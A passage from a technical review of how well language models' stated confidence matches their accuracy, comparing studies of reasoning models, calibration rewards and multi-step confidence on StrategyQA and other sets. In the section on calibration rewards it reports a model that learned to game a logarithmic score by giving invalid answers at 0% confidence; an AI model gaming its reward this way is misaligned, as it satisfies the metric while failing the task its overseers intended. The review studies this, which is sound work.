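| Worked examples | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 (56.6%) | 5.1 (55.4%) | 20.4 (45.0%) |
| 1 | 27.5 (48.8%) | 15.4 (59.8%) | 15.4 (61.9%) |
| 2 | 20.6 (55.4%) | 17.0 (62.1%) | 17.4 (65.4%) |
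| 3 | 24.3 (55.0%) | 19.2 (59.5%) | 17.2 (66.0%) |
| 4 | 24.2 (56.2%) | 18.8 (61.8%) | 16.1 (67.2%) |
| 8 | 22.7 (57.5%) | 19.0 (61.2%) | 15.2 or 19.3 (about 66%) |

The paper gives two values for the 30B model with eight examples, 15.2 in one table and 19.3 in another, so it's unclear whether going from four examples to eight helped or hurt.

Across all their tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that calibration tended to get worse with the first few examples and then improve with more. On StrategyQA, the ECE of the two smaller models rose sharply with one example and never fell back to its starting level. The 30B model's calibration instead improved with the first example. Without examples, it had answered only 45% of the questions correctly, which is worse than guessing, so it may not have understood the task.

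With no examples, the 13B model had the lowest ECE in the table and an accuracy of 55%. An ECE this low is of almost no use, as with the random guesser. Adding examples raised the model's accuracy by a few points and its confidence by more.

The differences between two, three and four examples are too small to interpret. For the 30B model with two examples, the standard deviation of the ECE over the ten repetitions was 7.0, several times larger than any of these differences for that model.

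Temperature scaling had worked for Guo and colleagues' classifiers, but it did not work well when Zhang and colleagues tried it with LLaMA 2. A more flexible method that also sorts the adjusted confidences into bins reduced the average ECE to about 10 or less on most sets. These tests used text classification, such as judging whether a film review was positive, so either method might behave differently on implicit questions.

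### Does writing out the reasoning help or hurt?

The studies seem to disagree about whether written reasoning improves calibration. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought can make calibration worse. Lyu and colleagues found that every form of written reasoning improved the average Brier score for every model except LLaMA 7B. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, written reasoning reduced GPT-3.5's ECE on StrategyQA from 26.0 to 22.0.

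Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each team measured. Zhang and colleagues used the probability of the answer token, which a model calculates after producing a line of reasoning, so the probability can be high even when the reasoning is wrong. Agreement compares 40 separate lines of reasoning, so an error that appears in only some of them can lower the score. Written reasoning also generally raised accuracy, which itself improves the Brier score, so a better Brier score doesn't prove that the models' confidence had become a better guide to whether their answers were right.

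Zhang and colleagues include a StrategyQA example in which LLaMA 7B's answer contradicts its reasoning. The question was "Is the voice of the Genie from Disney's Aladdin still alive?" LLaMA 7B wrote that the voice was still alive but answered "False", with 62% confidence. The two larger models wrote that Robin Williams had voiced the Genie and had died in August 2014, and they also answered "False", with 77% and 85% confidence.

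The paper gives "True" as the correct answer, which must be a mistake, since Williams voiced the Genie and died in 2014. All three models therefore answered correctly, although the 7B model's reason contradicted its answer and only the two larger models gave the right reason. Under the paper's answer key, all three count as wrong, and the 30B model counts as the most overconfident, even though its facts were correct and its confidence was the most justified.

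## Whether longer reasoning improves calibration, 2025 to 2026

In the tests of 2023 and 2024, models usually wrote a few sentences of reasoning, and only when the prompt asked for it. Reasoning models write far more because developers train them to work through a problem at length before answering. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and is rewarded for right answers, making it more likely to repeat the steps that led to them. In its reasoning, such a model may settle on one answer, consider another and return to the first.

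Two studies appear to disagree about how longer reasoning affects stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones in 33 of 36 comparisons. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models are typically overconfident, and more so when they reason for longer. Only the second study included implicit questions.

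### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Three of the six, R1-Distill-Qwen, QwQ and OR1-Preview, share a base with the chat model Qwen2.5-Instruct. The others are from the GLM-4, EXAONE 3.5 and Qwen3 families. Qwen3 is a single model whose long reasoning can be switched on or off.

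The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two were the factual datasets TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and the other four were the math and non-math parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which contain difficult multiple-choice questions. None of the six is a set of implicit questions.

The prompt told the model to reason to an answer, assess its confidence in it, and then choose one of ten phrases, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Some reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence unprompted, so the researchers inserted a sentence that started them off. These are the results on the factual questions for three of the pairs:

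| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
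| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

Yoon and colleagues chose factual questions because written reasoning adds little accuracy there. Higher accuracy therefore can't explain the lower ECE, although it could in many of the earlier tests. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was better calibrated than GLM-4 despite scoring seven points lower on accuracy. The reasoning models were less uniformly confident. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct chose one of the two highest confidence phrases for more than 80% of its answers, whereas R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range, though it rarely went below 55%.

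The paper's tables support a count of 32, not 33. A comparison counts only if the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC, and R1-Distill-Qwen had a worse ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct on MMLU-Pro's math questions (0.105 against 0.094). The rows for QwQ and for Qwen3 with reasoning are also identical to three decimal places on all six groups of questions, which suggests a copying error. Without one of those rows, the count is 26 of 30. The conclusion probably still holds for Qwen3, because in a separate run in which models chose a phrase with no percentage attached, its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.079 with reasoning and 0.169 without.

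Most of the exceptions were in AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues traced these to a hint from the answer options. An ordinary model tended to state 95% confidence when its own answer was among the options, and 85% when its answer was missing and it picked the closest option. These two levels were enough to rank its answers fairly well, even though both were usually far too high.

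### One model with more or less reasoning

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They did not include non-reasoning models for comparison. They asked for confidence from 0 to 100 using four prompts based on earlier work: plain, chain of thought, multi-step and top-K. The choice of prompt made little difference, probably because these models write out their reasoning anyway.

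The questions came from StrategyQA and four other sets: ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions chosen because GPT-4 had got them wrong at least once). The researchers reported ECE and the largest gap in any single bin, but not AUROC, so it is hard to tell from their results whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

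The models usually stated more than 85% confidence, often when they were wrong. They looked well calibrated on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where they got over 90% right, and badly calibrated on SimpleQA, where they got less than 40% right. Across the five sets, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.69 for Claude and −1 for Gemini, the latter as one would expect from a model whose confidence hardly changes.

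Mei and colleagues gave Claude and o3-mini low, medium and high reasoning budgets, but could not adequately control the amount of reasoning in the other two models. On GPQA, going from low to high raised average accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by more. On average across all five datasets, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning".

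That statement rests partly on SimpleQA and partly on questions that a model answered wrongly at all three budgets. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so ECE equals the model's average confidence in these wrong answers, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. But this selection leaves out every question that longer reasoning corrected, and confidence may have risen as much or more on the right answers. In that case, confidence could have become a better guide to which answers were right.

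### The results on StrategyQA

StrategyQA is the only set of implicit questions in either study. Mei and colleagues give its ECE scores only in charts, and they list it with GPQA and SimpleQA among the sets on which the models were poorly calibrated. Accuracy on StrategyQA and GPQA was about 10 to 20 points lower than on the two easier sets. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest ECE on StrategyQA, although Claude was the best calibrated on most of the other sets.

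A larger reasoning budget barely changed accuracy or ECE on StrategyQA. Mei and colleagues attribute this to the dataset being easy, with accuracy already high, although elsewhere they list it among the challenging datasets. Another possible explanation is that a model that has missed the hidden step spends the extra reasoning on the wrong steps. Some of the errors may also be in the answer key, as with the question about whether members of The Police could make arrests, and longer reasoning cannot correct those.

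Another test, a second look, worked like self-probing except that the second session included the model's reasoning as well as its answer. It used three prompts: a neutral one, one with an instruction to look for flaws, and one with the same instruction but without the confidence the model had first stated. Averaged over Claude, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, ECE on StrategyQA fell with the first two prompts and rose slightly with the third. On SimpleQA, the neutral prompt raised ECE and the other two lowered it.

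These effects may be opposite because a model told to look for flaws lowers its confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, which helps where most answers are wrong and can hurt where most are right. The averages also hide differences between models. Claude became more overconfident after reviewing its answers, especially on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. Both o3-mini and Claude answered one GPQA chemistry question incorrectly. When told to look for flaws, o3-mini lowered its confidence from 95% to 75%, but Claude found none and raised its confidence from 90% to 95%.

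The top-K prompt asked for five guesses, which makes little sense on StrategyQA because each question has only two possible answers. The study's StrategyQA averages include results from that prompt.

### How far the two studies conflict

Reasoning models can be overconfident and still better calibrated than ordinary models. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.195, which is far from good but much better than Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.297. Mei and colleagues tested no ordinary models, so they could not have detected such an improvement.

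The wording of the prompt explains more of the difference. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain probability instead of one of ten phrases, which is closer to what Mei and colleagues did, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184, barely below Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.195 under the same prompt. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models had a slightly or clearly higher ECE than their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models' advantage in ECE therefore depended partly on the list of phrases. They still ranked answers better under the plain-probability prompt, with an AUROC 5 to 15 points higher in all eight comparisons.

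A sharper conflict appears in a third study. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested some of the same models as Yoon and colleagues, and found that one of them was worse calibrated than its ordinary counterpart on factual questions. They compared three stages of training. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the ordinary model. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B shares its base but learned to reason by imitating long solutions written by a version of DeepSeek R1. Skywork-OR1 is R1-Distill-Qwen after further reinforcement learning. All of them stated confidence as a percentage. Again, there were no implicit questions. The table gives ECE:

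| Question set | Ordinary | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition math) | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 0.472 | 0.152 | 0.074 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |

Most of the improvement in calibration on AIME came from better answers. Accuracy rose from 10% for the ordinary model to 66% for R1-Distill-Qwen. If both models were overconfident at every level, average confidence also rose, from about 85% to about 90%. But AUROC increased from 0.695 to 0.813, and then to 0.928 for Skywork-OR1, so confidence also became a better indicator of which answers were wrong.

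On the factual questions, accuracy hardly changed, and imitation made calibration worse. One reason may be that reasoning models seldom decline to answer. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 times and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B only 76 times. On the questions that only R1-Distill-Qwen attempted, it was right 3.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.717, which implies an average confidence of about 75% if it was overconfident throughout. Declining less often does not fully explain the worse calibration, because on the questions that both models attempted, each was right about 17% of the time and R1-Distill-Qwen still had a higher ECE (0.640 against 0.591).

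The remaining differences from Yoon and colleagues' study are the prompt and the difficulty of the questions. R1-Distill-Qwen got 73% right on TriviaQA and 7% on SimpleQA, so a model that tends to state 70% or 80% confidence looks well calibrated on TriviaQA and very badly calibrated on SimpleQA. Model size also matters. DeepSeek R1, which is much larger than R1-Distill-Qwen, had a lower ECE than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 on both factual sets, including 0.324 against 0.515 on SimpleQA.

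Zeng and colleagues also compared answers to the science questions by the length of the reasoning behind them. Longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower confidence. This may be compatible with the rising confidence that Mei and colleagues found, because the two comparisons differ in who set the length. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, the model decided how much to write, and it probably wrote more on questions it found hard. A model can be less confident on hard questions and still become more confident about any one question when given more time. ECE was roughly stable up to 10,000 tokens. Beyond that, it rose modestly for the smaller models, while DeepSeek R1's confidence fell further and its ECE remained lower.

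### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration of reasoning models to how they reconsider answers. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen had to name the Athenian reformer who set up the council of 500. It gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, wherever the researchers interrupted its reasoning, but its confidence rose when it recalled that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out.

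For questions that a model keeps getting wrong, Mei and colleagues propose the opposite mechanism, that further reasoning reinforces the original mistake. They compare this with a finding from psychology that people given more time to think become more confident even when their answers don't change. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) makes a similar claim based on 47 questions, but it reports an ECE of 0.015 alongside a gap of more than 0.25 between average confidence and accuracy. These figures can't both be correct, because ECE can't be smaller than that gap.

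Both mechanisms could operate on an implicit question, where reconsidering helps only if the model reconsiders its plan as well as its facts. A model that made BART's mistake about lifeboats could check the depth of the sea twice and weigh several figures for how deep a lifeboat can dive, becoming more confident each time without questioning the plan.

Yoon and colleagues tested their explanation by stopping each model at 11 points, from the start to the end of its reasoning, and having it answer at once. They used only the factual questions, where stopping early has little effect on accuracy. The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily as they wrote more. The ordinary models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best with no reasoning.

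The researchers then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had the model answer again using the edited text. In one version, they cut the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed expressions of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 removed every alternative and change of direction, leaving only what supported the final answer.

| Reasoning given to the model | TriviaQA ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | AUROC |
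|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage on confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy stayed within about a point of the original in all three edited versions. Removing the alternatives raised ECE the most, to about the level seen with no reasoning. Removing the passage on confidence had little effect, so the model's confidence must depend mainly on its reasoning about the question.

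However, the experiment does not fully separate alternatives from expressions of doubt. One published example asks which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant. In the original reasoning, the model writes that it is "not 100% certain" and considers Sweden and Norway. The version without alternatives omits both the doubt and the other countries, and consists of three plain statements in favor of Denmark. On TriviaQA, removing the doubt alone accounts for more than half of the rise in ECE. An editor that keeps only the evidence for one answer will also make that answer look more certain, whichever model reads the edited reasoning.

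Removing expressions of doubt also improved AUROC but worsened ECE. On TriviaQA, the model then stated either 95% or 65% confidence almost every time. Answers at 95% were generally right and those at 65% generally wrong, so the ranking was good even though both numbers were too high.

Ordinary models became better calibrated when they imitated this way of reasoning. With three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning in the prompt, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. Qwen2.5 and EXAONE-3.5 improved by much less. But forcing reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait" after they had finished did not consistently improve calibration. Mei and colleagues similarly found that a larger reasoning budget changed little on StrategyQA. Extra reasoning may not help a model that has already considered the alternatives it can generate.

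### Hard questions and easy ones

Difficulty alone can make the same model look overconfident on one test and underconfident on another. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models and six non-reasoning models, all released by 2025. Across all question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. None of the sets consists of implicit questions.

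Because question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, Michael and colleagues built one, LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty alone. The model learns a person's sex and the age $a$ that the person has reached, and guesses the age at death, $k$. It then states the probability that the guess is within $r$ years of the truth, where $r$ is 1, 5, 10 or 20. US government life tables give the actual probability,

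$$\Pr(k-r \le y \le k+r \mid y \ge a,\ \text{sex}),$$

where $y$ is the age at death. So the researchers can compare each stated confidence with a known probability, rather than with a single right or wrong outcome.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5% and the probability was 92.0%. On a straight line between these two points, confidence rises by about 0.56 points for each point of accuracy and equals accuracy at about 66%. If other tests followed this line, the models would be overconfident when they scored below 66% and underconfident when they scored above it. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence tracks accuracy imprecisely, so it varies less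 than accuracy does.

The reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the ordinary models, although their guesses were only slightly more accurate. Their confidence also correlated more strongly with the actual probability (0.94 against 0.48). Some of this may reflect newer and larger models, since the ordinary group included Claude Haiku 3 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. But DeepSeek R1 also had a lower ECE than DeepSeek-V3 (0.031 against 0.124).

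Reasoning models' good results on LifeEval may not carry over to implicit questions. The difficulty of a LifeEval question is obvious, since one year is a narrower target than 20, but nothing in an implicit question shows how hard it is.

### Rewarding truthful confidence

In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and stated confidence has no effect on it. A lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model was sure of. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to include confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model states a confidence $q$ with its answer $y$, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

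$$R = \mathbf{1}[y = y^*] - \bigl(q - \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\bigr)^2,$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer. The first term is the usual reward, and the second subtracts the answer's Brier score. A right answer at 100% confidence earns 1, a wrong answer at 0% earns 0, and a wrong answer at 100% earns −1.

To see why truthful confidence earns the most, let $p$ be the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is

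$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The model controls $q$, and the last term is zero only when $q = p$. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.49 if it states 70% confidence, 0.45 if it states 50%, and 0.40 if it states 100%. When $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so it is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

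Some scores that reward truthful confidence lack this second property. A logarithmic score adds $\log q$ to the reward for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Truthful confidence is again the best choice for any given answer. But with natural logarithms, a truthful model's expected reward is negative when its answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The model can get zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

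Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a toy prediction task. Trained with the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. This gave it a perfect ECE and Brier score, both 0.00, but its accuracy was also 0.00. Trained with the Brier score, it got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.22. Stating 34.4% confidence for every answer would have given almost the same Brier score (0.226). The model trained this way was therefore well calibrated, but its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because the task gave it little basis for doing so.

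SaySelf, a 2024 method, trains models to state their confidence. Yoon and colleagues list it among methods that fine-tune a model on examples labeled with confidence.

Implicit questions would test whether a calibration reward can do more than lower a model's average confidence. Suppose a model overlooks a hidden step in a third of the questions, gets those wrong and the rest right, and can't tell which are which. The reward is then highest if the model states 67% every time, which gives an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. On a single yes/no question where the model has no idea, stating 50% earns an expected 0.25, and stating 100% earns 0. Finding the missing step and becoming sure of the right answer would earn nearly 1, so the reward favors looking for the step over merely admitting doubt. But the reward depends only on the final answer and the stated confidence, so a model that guessed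 right by association and stated 100% would also earn the full reward.

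## Confidence across several steps and with retrieved evidence, 2022 to 2026

A calibration reward scores only the model's confidence in its final answer. When the answer takes several steps, a user may also want to know which step is doubtful, and a system that searches for evidence has to decide when it has found enough. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate confidence in each step and combine these estimates into confidence in the answer.

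### From three steps to one answer

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question in three steps: it finds the depth of the Black Sea, finds how deep sunlight travels, and compares the two. If it has a 90% chance of getting each step right and its errors are independent, the chance that all three steps are right is $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

The answer is right more often than that, because a chain with a mistake in it can still end in the right word. If it does so half the time,

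$$P(\text{right}) = 0.729 + 0.271 \times 0.5 = 0.8645,$$

or about 86%. Multiplying the step confidences, as Xiong and colleagues did with their step-by-step prompt, would give 73% confidence to answers that are right 86% of the time. If the answer were a name or a number, a broken chain would almost never end in the right one, and 73% would be about correct. The same figures imply that about 16% of the right yes/no answers rest on at least one false step.

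The calculation assumes that the 90% figures are calibrated, that the three steps are the right ones, and that a model that gets a step wrong still answers correctly half the time. Half is only a convenient average. A model that puts the depth of the Black Sea at 1,900 meters instead of 2,212 will still answer correctly, since it needs only a figure above 1,000, but a model that puts it at 200 meters will answer wrongly.

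With implicit questions, the model may also choose the wrong steps. If it finds the right plan only 80% of the time, the chance of a fully correct chain falls to 58%, and the chance of a right answer falls to 79%. Confidence in the individual steps would not reflect this, because a model can get every fact right while following a useless plan.

Mistakes also tend to come together, as in the Toyota Prius question, where each lookup depends on the one before. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time overall, the result depends on how the mistakes are spread:

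| How mistakes fall | All three steps right | Yes/no answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same chain | 70% | 85% |
| Independently | 72.9% | about 86% |
| Always together | 90% | 95% |

Multiplication needs no assumption of independence if each number is the chance that a step is right *given* that the earlier steps were right:

$$P(\text{all right}) = P(s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1)\,P(s_3 \mid s_1, s_2)$$

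When a model writes "90%" beside its third step, however, it is unclear whether the number takes the first two steps for granted.

### Showing people the answers to the sub-questions

The simplest way to use the steps is to show them to a person and let the person judge. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, tested whether this helps people predict a system's errors. They used HotpotQA, so the questions were explicit. Earlier researchers had used software to produce two single-hop sub-questions for each of 676 HotpotQA questions. One example asks for the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded the company Ignite! Learning. Its sub-questions ask who the businessman is (Neil Bush) and who his mother is (Barbara Bush).

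Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, T5 and BART, on the main questions only. They gave the models the paragraphs containing the evidence, asked the main questions and sub-questions separately, and checked the answers by hand. T5 got 85% of the sub-questions right when its answer to the main question was right, and 64% when that answer was wrong. For BART, the figures were 86% and 61%.

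The sub-answers therefore contain some information about the main answer, but less than the percentages suggest. The percentages correspond to 226 wrong sub-answers. T5 answered 617 of the 676 main questions correctly, so most of those wrong sub-answers, 184, came with a right main answer. A wrong sub-answer roughly doubled the chance of a wrong main answer, from 9% to 19%. Some of the right main answers that came with wrong sub-answers were probably due to shortcuts that earlier researchers had found in HotpotQA. Others may have occurred because the models had not been trained on sub-questions.

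For the experiment with people, the researchers chose 100 questions, half of which T5 had answered correctly. Fifty participants predicted whether T5 was right, and saw different combinations of information for different questions:

| What participants saw with the question | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| T5's answer | 58.2% |
| T5's answer and the sub-questions | 56.6% |
| T5's answer, the sub-questions and T5's answers to them | 63.5% |
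| The sub-questions and T5's answers to them, but not its main answer | 53.1% |

Participants given the full set of information scored five points above the 50% expected from guessing, a real but modest gain. The sub-questions alone did not help, and the sub-answers hardly helped when participants couldn't see the main answer. This suggests that participants were partly checking whether the sub-answers agreed with the main answer. For example, if T5 answered the main question with Barbara Bush but named someone else as Neil Bush's mother, one of the two answers had to be wrong.

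Participants remained too trusting. If the reported recall refers to right answers, as seems likely, they accepted about two-thirds of T5's wrong answers when they saw only the answer, and more than half when they also saw the sub-questions and sub-answers.

The benefit could be larger for implicit questions, because their sub-questions would also reveal the plan, and a person might immediately see that it was wrong. Xie and colleagues did not test this. They avoided datasets with fixed answers such as yes and no because a model fine-tuned on those may be unable to answer a sub-question with anything else.

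### A score for each piece of evidence

People are too slow to check every chain, so later researchers asked the model to score its own evidence. Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, had models write each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Tokyo Tower, height, 333 m). Each triplet and the final answer got separate confidence scores.

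They looked for right answers that rest on false facts, which they call spuriously correct. Their example asks whether Quentin Tarantino or Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award first. The model gives 1994 for Tarantino, with 90% confidence, and 1980 for Kurosawa, with 30%. It answers "Kurosawa" with 80% confidence. The answer is right, but Kurosawa's first award came in 1951, not 1980. The error does not affect the answer, because both dates are before 1994, but it would mislead a user who relied on the date.

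Ishii and colleagues cite earlier work that found such cases in 31% of instances in JEMHopQA, a Japanese set of questions with two or three hops. The three-step calculation above puts them at only about 14% of all answers. Comparisons like the one between the two directors may explain part of the difference, since a date can be wrong by decades and still lead to the right answer.

The main experiment used 1,000 JEMHopQA questions, a third of them yes/no. GPT-4.1 compared each triplet with the dataset's own facts, and its verdicts agreed with people's in at least 93% of a sample of 300. The researchers compared several sources of confidence. One was the stated percentage for each triplet. Another was agreement, the share of ten samples that contained the same triplet. They also used token probabilities where they had access to them, and a baseline in which the model stated one confidence for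 its whole chain. These are the ECE scores for the evidence:

| Source of confidence | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated percentage for the whole chain | 0.295 | 0.285 | 0.516 |
| Stated percentage for each triplet | 0.297 | 0.316 | 0.508 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.172 | 0.190 | 0.107 |
| Token probability | 0.095 | – | – |

Ishii and colleagues credit the improvement over the baseline to the finer detail, but their table only partly supports this explanation. Models were about as badly calibrated when they stated a percentage for each triplet as when they stated one for the whole chain, and the large gains came from measuring confidence in another way. Temperature scaling also removed most of the baseline's error for GPT-4.1-mini, lowering its ECE to 0.064, compared with 0.072 for token probability after the same correction.

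The finer-grained triplet scores matter more for finding the bad evidence. They separated spuriously correct answers from soundly correct ones with an AUROC of up to 0.84, better than a single score for the whole output. The 0.84 is the best result among several models and methods, so a user who picked one in advance should expect less. Asking for confidence in the evidence also improved the calibration of confidence in the answer by up to 43%.

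Agreement has the same weakness here as on whole answers. If a model has learned the wrong year for Kurosawa's award, it may write that year in all ten samples. A model can also score only the evidence it writes down. If it doesn't compare dates when answering the question about Aristotle's laptop, there is no triplet about dates to receive a low score.

### When any doubtful step counts as a failed answer

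Scores for separate steps still have to be combined. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026) tested a strict rule for doing so on StrategyQA. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for documents and adds them to the model's prompt. In their system, a planner decides what to look up in Wikipedia, an evaluator judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and a generator writes the answer.

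For the planner and evaluator, the researchers generated the output ten more times and measured how far the new versions differed in meaning from the one that the system had used. For the generator, they used P(True), the model's own probability that its answer was correct. They then entered the three scores in a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each has a probability that depends on the events leading to it:

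$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \text{parents of } X_i)$$

A final node represents the whole answer and counts as a success only if the planner, the evaluator and the generator all succeed. Donaldson and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They used 200 questions from each dataset and two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 Nano, both far weaker than the strongest models available in 2026.

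| Score | StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 | StrategyQA, GPT-4.1 Nano | HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, planner | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| AUROC, evaluator | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| AUROC, generator | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| AUROC, combined | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| ECE, generator | 0.370 | 0.423 | 0.250 | 0.274 |
| ECE, combined | 0.481 | 0.494 | 0.138 | 0.112 |
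| Brier score, combined | 0.483 | 0.482 | 0.202 | 0.179 |

On StrategyQA, the combined score was slightly worse than the generator's score at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it was very poorly calibrated. Its Brier score was 0.48, almost twice the random guesser's 0.25.

With three independent steps at 90% confidence, the strict rule predicts failure 27% of the time. A yes/no answer would be wrong only about 14% of the time, because a broken chain still has about an even chance of producing the right answer. The strict rule leaves out that chance, and the resulting error grows as confidence in the steps falls.

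Judging by the study's other scores, the models got roughly 55% to 60% of StrategyQA questions right. An ECE of 0.48 or 0.49 then implies that the combined score put the average answer's chance of being right at only about 10%. If answers from broken chains were given a 50% chance of being right, that 10% would become $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.5 = 55\%$, close to the models' estimated accuracy. This correction would remove most of the calibration error and leave AUROC unchanged, since the answers would stay in the same order.

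Donaldson and colleagues propose that results are better on HotpotQA because combining scores helps when uncertainty builds up over several stages, and they call StrategyQA the simpler benchmark. But StrategyQA's decompositions average 2.9 steps, while HotpotQA questions typically need two hops. A more likely reason is that HotpotQA mostly asks for names, dates and other open answers, which a model seldom gets right after a reasoning error. The models also got most of these questions wrong, so a score that nearly always predicted failure was nearly always correct. On HotpotQA, the combined score's AUROC was less than 0.02 higher than the generator's, a difference too small to rely on with 200 questions.

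The planner's scores on StrategyQA are the most informative for implicit questions. Its AUROC was below 0.5 with both models, so plans that changed between samples were no more likely to lead to wrong answers than plans that stayed the same. This may be because the main problem is a bad plan that the model produces every time. A question may also have several good plans, and a model that switches between them will look uncertain.

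Donaldson and colleagues point out that the strict rule can't exclude a worthless score. They suggest that the rule's pessimism may be useful where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. On StrategyQA, though, the rule would have flagged almost every answer.

### Calibrating whole paths on knowledge graphs

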